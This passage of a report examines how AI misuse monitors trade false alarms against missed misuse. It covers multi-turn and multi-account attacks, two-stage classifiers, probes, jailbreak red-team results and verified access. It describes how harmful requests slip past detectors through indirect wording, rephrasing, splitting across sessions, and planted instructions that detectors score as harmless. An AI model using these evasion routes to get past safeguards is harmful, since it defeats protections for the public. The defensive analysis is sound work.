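Biology has the same problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a protein-sequence classifier that raised three false alarms. All three proteins have uses in medicine or basic research, but one comes from a tick and the other two from bacteria. The harmful proteins that the classifier missed were ambiguous in the same way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a model may refuse routine work and let through a hazard that the request doesn't name.

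It is also hard to decide which of these requests belong in a benign set. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three security experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups. They had to discuss borderline cases, because the right group often depended on details the request left out, such as whether the sender had permission to test a system. The researchers kept only the requests that all three experts agreed on.

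Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology research projects that worried the company. In two of them, on venoms and other toxins, its classifier left the work "largely unimpeded". This was by design, because the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. In another project, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. It concluded that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, and that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

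These cases show that the problem occurs in practice. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what share of dual-use misuse gets through.

### Misuse spread over several messages

A user can also divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless one at a time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated conversations in which a user gave an AI agent such a task in three to thirteen parts. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, while one given the whole conversation caught 96%.

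The 10% limit is far looser than a zero-error requirement. A simple model suggests what happens at stricter limits. It assumes that every conversation has 20 messages, whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless messages and 0.5 for harmful ones.

| Limit on false alarms | Recall when any one message can trigger a flag | Recall when the monitor averages all 20 scores |
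|---|---|---|
| 1% of harmless conversations | 5% | 46% |
| None in 1,000 harmless conversations (typical result) | 0.5% | 17% |

Averaging helps because it cancels out most of the random variation between messages but keeps the small difference between harmful and harmless ones. The stricter limit still reduces recall for both monitors.

Giving a monitor more of the conversation doesn't help if it checks for the wrong thing. Pramod and colleagues also tested prompt injections, using conversations in which the agent ignored the planted instructions as harmless examples. The monitor given the full conversation flagged at least 63% of these at any threshold, so it could meet a zero-false-positive requirement only by being switched off. A version that judged only the agent's actions caught 99.7% of the harmful conversations at a 10% false-positive rate. One language model wrote nearly all of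 the conversations, so results on real traffic may differ.

### Misuse spread over several accounts

Misuse is even harder to detect when the steps are spread over different accounts, because no single conversation contains the whole task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues simulated such attacks with exercises from cybersecurity competitions (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all attacks within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

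Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and examines suspicious groups together. They hid the attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. When both monitors wrongly blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations, the new one caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one 55%. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to block 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9%. The new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. All these false-positive rates are well above what most published safeguards allow.

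Real attackers already split their work across sessions. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which the attackers gave Anthropic's Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes other operations that would be hard to spot one message at a time:

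- A company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. It sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange.
- A buyer used Claude to obtain goods for Russia's government and defence industry. Anthropic calls the requests for quotes and suppliers "individually mundane".
- Operators linked to Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

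Anthropic found and stopped these operations, so they did not escape detection altogether. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reports banning 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation. Neither report estimates how much misuse the company never found.

### How the kinds of miss compare

| Kind of miss | Why a zero-error gate favours it | Strength of the evidence |
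|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in indirect wording | They score close to harmless prompts, so a higher threshold lets them through first. | Strong at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%: seven monitors missed many of them, and the text-guard results held for a second model. Nobody tested literal zero, but misses could only increase. |
| Harmful requests that no keyword rule covers | Narrow rules rarely match anything harmless, so they pass. | Direct evidence at literal zero, but from a small test: 0 of 50 harmful requests caught. |
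| Attacks reworded to avoid fixed phrases | The benign set contains no attacks, so the test can't reveal that a rule is brittle. | Limited: rewording cut blocking by 15 to 25 percentage points on simulated chatbots, with no measure of false alarms. |
| Dual-use requests | The same request can appear in the benign set, which rules out flagging it for anyone. | The reasoning is strong and real cases support it, but there is no measured miss rate. |
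| Misuse spread over several messages | Each message resembles harmless ones. | Moderate: one simulated benchmark, with 78% recall for single messages and 96% for whole conversations at a 10% false-positive rate. |
| Misuse spread over several accounts | No single conversation shows enough to justify a flag. | Moderate: one simulation, in which an ordinary monitor caught about 20% of attacks, plus real cases without a miss rate. |

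## Controlling false alarms without demanding zero

Developers can keep false alarms rare without requiring zero in a test set. They can check each flag again before acting on it, weigh false alarms against misses, wait for more evidence about an account, or choose a response that does little damage when a flag is wrong. Each method misses misuse in a different way. None of the published systems described here aims for zero false alarms, and the strictest refuse between 0.03% and 0.1% of live traffic.

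### Two-stage screening

In a two-stage system, the first detector's flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal:

1. A cheap detector scores every exchange.
2. If the score is below a loose threshold, the user gets the reply as usual.
3. If it is above, a slower and more accurate detector examines the exchange.
4. The system refuses only if the second detector also objects.

The developer can set the first threshold on known attacks, low enough to flag nearly all of them, and the second on harmless traffic. Let r₁ and f₁ be the first detector's recall and false-positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ the second detector's rates on the items it receives. Then

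combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined FPR = f₁ × f₂

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10 million daily requests are harmful. If the first detector flags 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, it sends 95 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones to the second. If the second detector then flags 90% of those harmful requests and 0.2% of the harmless ones, the system refuses about 86 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 85.5% and its FPR is 0.01%. The first detector alone would have refused about 500,000 harmless requests.

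The second detector doesn't receive the five harmful requests that the first one let through, so even a perfect second stage could not raise recall above 95%. Requiring zero false positives from the first stage would therefore defeat the purpose of using two stages. In the earlier model with normally distributed scores, a threshold set to give no false positives on 1,000 harmless examples typically left 12% recall, and no second stage could improve on that.

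The second detector's rates must also be measured on the items it receives, which are the harder ones. A detector that flags 0.1% of all harmless traffic would flag 10,000 of the 10 million requests. If all 10,000 are among the 500,000 that the first stage passes on, f₂ is 2% rather than 0.1%, and the combined FPR falls only to 0.1%.

### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system without this second check. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's reply, and a flag from either blocked the exchange. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by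 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request, because some harmful replies look innocent on their own. Then they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe on the protected model, and the second stage averages the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

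Paid participants attacked each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, old design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
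|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Between the first two rows, refusals and discovered vulnerabilities both fell by about half. Cunningham and colleagues had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the new design's robustness came from better information rather than from flagging more. Better information can reduce false alarms and missed misuse at the same time.

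In the last step, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while vulnerabilities fell, which could be the ordinary trade-off or chance. Attackers found only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. That count is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per 1,000, higher than the old design's measured rate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find some for the version in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

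The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of that, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to computation. It describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the old design on live traffic.

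The 0.05% covers all traffic, including any real misuse, so the false-positive rate may be slightly lower.

One other test comes closer to measuring recall than vulnerabilities per attempt does. Cunningham and colleagues ran the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. In Karne's test, two activation probes caught barely a fifth of the indirect requests that the model answered, with a false-positive limit ten times higher. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic's probe covers one narrow subject that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, and it can also read the reply, which must contain the harmful content for the attack to be useful.

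Combining detectors also worked better here than in Karne's test, where the monitors tended to miss the same requests. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers, which is a reason to avoid refusing requests based on the probe alone.

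### Google's probes and OpenAI's recall figure

Google uses activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a version with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. The best combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone. The margins of error were wide, and the researchers chose the thresholds by trying many on the test data, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

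The separate results for the probe and for the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, show which errors a combination has to fix:

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
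| Attacks that develop over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests that a language model disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was worst at detecting disguised requests and gradual attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many of these. A second check by that model could therefore help, but only with requests the probe scores high enough to pass on. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector. Their work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

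OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports monitor recall for a difficult set of biology requests. Testers attempted six new tasks based on novel biological threat scenarios, and OpenAI's safeguards reached "an early 93.5% recall" on the key prompts. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate for this result, so it can't be compared with the results above. The company argues that one missed reply matters less than it may seem, because an attacker would need help with many steps. If misses were independent, a detector with 93.5% recall would miss three requests in a row about 0.03% of the time. But misses probably aren't independent, since someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

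### Missed attacks that do not look uncertain

Two-stage systems often send a case to the second stage only when the first detector is unsure, so they don't catch the first detector's confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of a collection of harmless prompts. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of 1% or less of being attacks. Sending only middling scores to a second stage would have let these attacks through.

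The low thresholds partly explain this result, as Biswas points out. They lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack below them necessarily had a very low score. But the missed attacks were well below even these thresholds, with average scores two to thirty times lower.

A second check can still catch attacks that score low on the first, because the developer can lower the first-stage threshold. This works only if the attacks still score higher than most harmless items, so the objection is strongest where the detector fails to rank them that way. Biswas placed instructions inside documents that redirect the model without containing anything harmful. On these, the three detectors had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.63, close to guessing. To send enough of these attacks to the second check, a developer would have to send a large share of all documents.

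A fourth detector, a general language model that Biswas asked to judge the same documents, had a different problem. Its threshold came from another kind of prompt, so it missed 80.5% of the attacks despite an AUROC of 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Here a looser threshold would catch more attacks, and a second stage could deal with the extra false alarms.

A second check can also fail because it is no better than the first. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small security model with a fast mode that returns only a probability and a slow mode that writes an answer. The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resemble them.

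| Method | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast mode, with the slow mode judging scores from 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Slow mode alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Compared with the first row, passing uncertain cases to the slow mode raised recall by 5.5 percentage points but more than doubled the false alarms. Most of that change came from a lower threshold. The combined system flagged anything that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 without a second check, and about 20 of its 31 false alarms fell in that range. Compared with using the fast mode alone at 0.2, adding the slow mode cleared about three harmless requests and let through about 22 harmful ones. The slow mode was needed for 34% of requests, so the combination used less compute than running the slow mode on everything,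 but it was not more accurate.

The same design had mixed results on other tasks. In a review of program code for security flaws, the fast mode averaged 84.1% accuracy over flawed and sound code, the slow mode 88.8% and the combination 90.2%. In recognising whether a model had refused a request, the fast mode was right 96.5% of the time, the slow mode 76.7% and the combination 82.3%. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a second check helps when the two modes make different mistakes, but it does harm when the first is simply more accurate.

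### Budgets based on the cost of each error

A developer can also choose a threshold by deciding how bad each kind of error is. Let C_miss be the cost of a missed harmful request and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the average cost per request is

b × (1 − r) × C_miss + (1 − b) × f × C_alarm

The developer calculates this total for every threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest. A zero-error gate sets C_alarm so high that no number of extra detections could justify a single false alarm in the test set.

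Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds in a similar way, giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Although the false-positive rate has ten times the weight, a missed attack counts for far more than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests are far more numerous. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

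One comparison of detectors gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2, because an occasional flag on such questions was considered acceptable. A developer who demands zero flags on an over-refusal benchmark does the opposite, setting the strictest limit on false alarms for the prompts that are hardest to tell from misuse.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms can also favour a strict threshold. In the normal-curve model, moving from a threshold that gives no false positives on 1,000 examples to one that allows a 1% false-positive rate raises recall from 12% to 37%. Among 10 million requests with 100 harmful ones, the looser threshold catches 25 more harmful requests and raises about 93,000 more false alarms, or some 3,700 for each extra detection. That trade is worthwhile at the ratio implied by Google's weights, but not for a detector of mild spam or one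 whose flags close accounts.

The method's weakness is that nobody has measured these costs, and the base rate is usually also a guess. But the assumptions are written down, so others can dispute them.

### Pooling evidence over time

A single flag is weak evidence when misuse is rare, as Axelsson showed for intrusion alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on a flag. It derives the optimal waiting time, then a simpler rule because the optimal one is hard to apply in many situations. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than policies common in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which trigger action after a fixed number of alarms.

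Suppose 100 of 10 million accounts belong to people misusing the service. If the earlier detector, with 80% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate, checks one request from each account, only 1.6% of its flags are correct. If it checks two requests from each account and the system acts only when both are flagged, the system catches 64 misusers and wrongly acts on two or three other accounts. About 96% of the accounts it acts on then belong to misusers.

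False alarms are not random, although the calculation assumes they are. A virologist whose ordinary work triggers the detector today will trigger it tomorrow too. If one harmless account in 10,000 is like this, the rule wrongly flags another 1,000 people, and only 6% of the accounts it flags belong to misusers. Repeated flags can show that an account is unusual, but a reviewer still has to find out why.

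Waiting also gives the user more time, which matters a great deal if one reply contains the dangerous information but little for a fraud that takes months. Developers therefore tend to combine immediate checks with evidence from several conversations. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it could look more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, and OpenAI runs automated systems on GPT-5.6 to look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

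### Matching the response to the certainty

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response it triggers, so one detector can use several thresholds, each with a different response.

| Response to a flag | What a false alarm costs | False alarms a developer can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Send the exchange to a second detector | Some computing, perhaps a short delay | Several per cent of traffic; Anthropic's probe passes on 5.5% |
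| Refuse one request or switch to a weaker model | A lost or poorer reply | A small fraction of a per cent; Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% |
| Have a person review the account | Staff time and some loss of privacy | As many as the reviewers can read carefully |
| Close the account or report the user to the police | Possibly lasting harm to an innocent person | As close to none as possible |

A rough detector can be useful in the first row and harmful in the second. Mayoral-Vilches used the fast mode to guard AI agents against planted instructions. It cut successful attacks from 16 of 64 to 4, but it also cut the number of harmless tasks the agents completed from 23 of 32 to 13. With the slow mode, 2 attacks succeeded and the agents completed 22 harmless tasks.

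OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes refusals less disruptive. The cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI expected them to hinder legitimate users, so it added the retry option.

The response can also depend on the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use security requests it normally answers and monitors read more of the surrounding context. This spares most users the extra refusals. But the risk assessment can also produce false positives, and a user it wrongly flags will be refused repeatedly rather than once.

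### Verified access for professionals

The text of a dual-use request doesn't show who is asking or why, so the developer verifies a person's identity and purpose, then applies looser safeguards to that person's account. This lets the developer keep the general safeguards strict without blocking the people most likely to trigger them.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders, began with a limited set of organisations for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, a version of this access called Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. This shows that the looser safeguards no longer obstruct defensive work, but it doesn't measure how much misuse they would let through.

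Verified accounts are also valuable to attackers. OpenAI plans for threats such as compromised trusted identities and use outside an approved scope, so verified accounts still need monitoring. Independent researchers and students may find it harder to prove who they are than staff of large organisations, and while they wait for verification they face the general safeguards and their false alarms.

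### Fresh harmless samples from live traffic

To keep a threshold on target, a developer can go on measuring with the traffic that the detector actually meets:

1. Run the detector on live traffic without acting on its flags.
2. Have people review a random sample of the exchanges it flags.
3. Set the threshold to meet the chosen budget.
4. Repeat this after any change to the detector or the protected model, and at regular intervals.

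Thresholds can be too strict or too lenient. Those that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions flagged far too many real users. By contrast, the first two systems built by Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, so the team could loosen the thresholds and catch more misuse within the same budget.

In one of Mayoral-Vilches's tests, a lower threshold caught more attacks without adding any false alarms. The fast mode screened 165 documents containing planted instructions and 70 harmless ones, and ranked them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). At a threshold of 0.5, chosen beforehand, it caught 21 attacks and flagged nothing harmless. At 0.2 it caught 88, again with no false alarms. A developer who checked only for false alarms would have had no reason to prefer 0.2. Seventy harmless documents are too few to show that 0.2 is safe,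 since the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%.

Live traffic also contains misuse, so it is a poor benign set for a zero-error gate. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300,000 will contain about three harmful requests. Unless reviewers remove them, the earlier 1/(k + 1) rule limits average recall to 25%. A 0.05% false-positive budget allows 150 flags in the same sample, so three harmful requests barely change the threshold.

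Privacy limits what developers can collect. When OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave, it uses only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models. A set of benign conversations drawn the same way would leave out everyone else, perhaps including professionals who do confidential work.

### Where near-zero error is still right

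Some actions do so much harm to an innocent person that almost no error is acceptable. Someone whose account is permanently closed can lose years of work, and a report to the police can lead to a search or an arrest that can't be undone. In the example of 10 million requests a day, a system that took either action on every flag would wrongly punish up to 5,000 people daily at a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

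Requiring zero false positives from the detector is still the wrong way to protect them. A detector that meets this requirement in testing can still raise false alarms in live traffic, and its recall might be close to zero. Missing a real threat to someone's life is also far worse than missing spam, so a detector for such threats needs high recall more than most detectors do.

The strict standard should apply to the final decision. The two-stage detector from the first example would send reviewers about 1,085 flags a day, which would take about 11 people to review at twelve flags an hour each. They would see 86 of the 100 harmful requests. If they confirmed one in 1,000 false flags, the system would wrongly punish about one person a day, which is still too many if the penalty is a police report. Before making such reports, the developer would have to add a second reviewer or require evidence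 from outside the flagged conversation. It would also have to offer a quick appeal against account closures.
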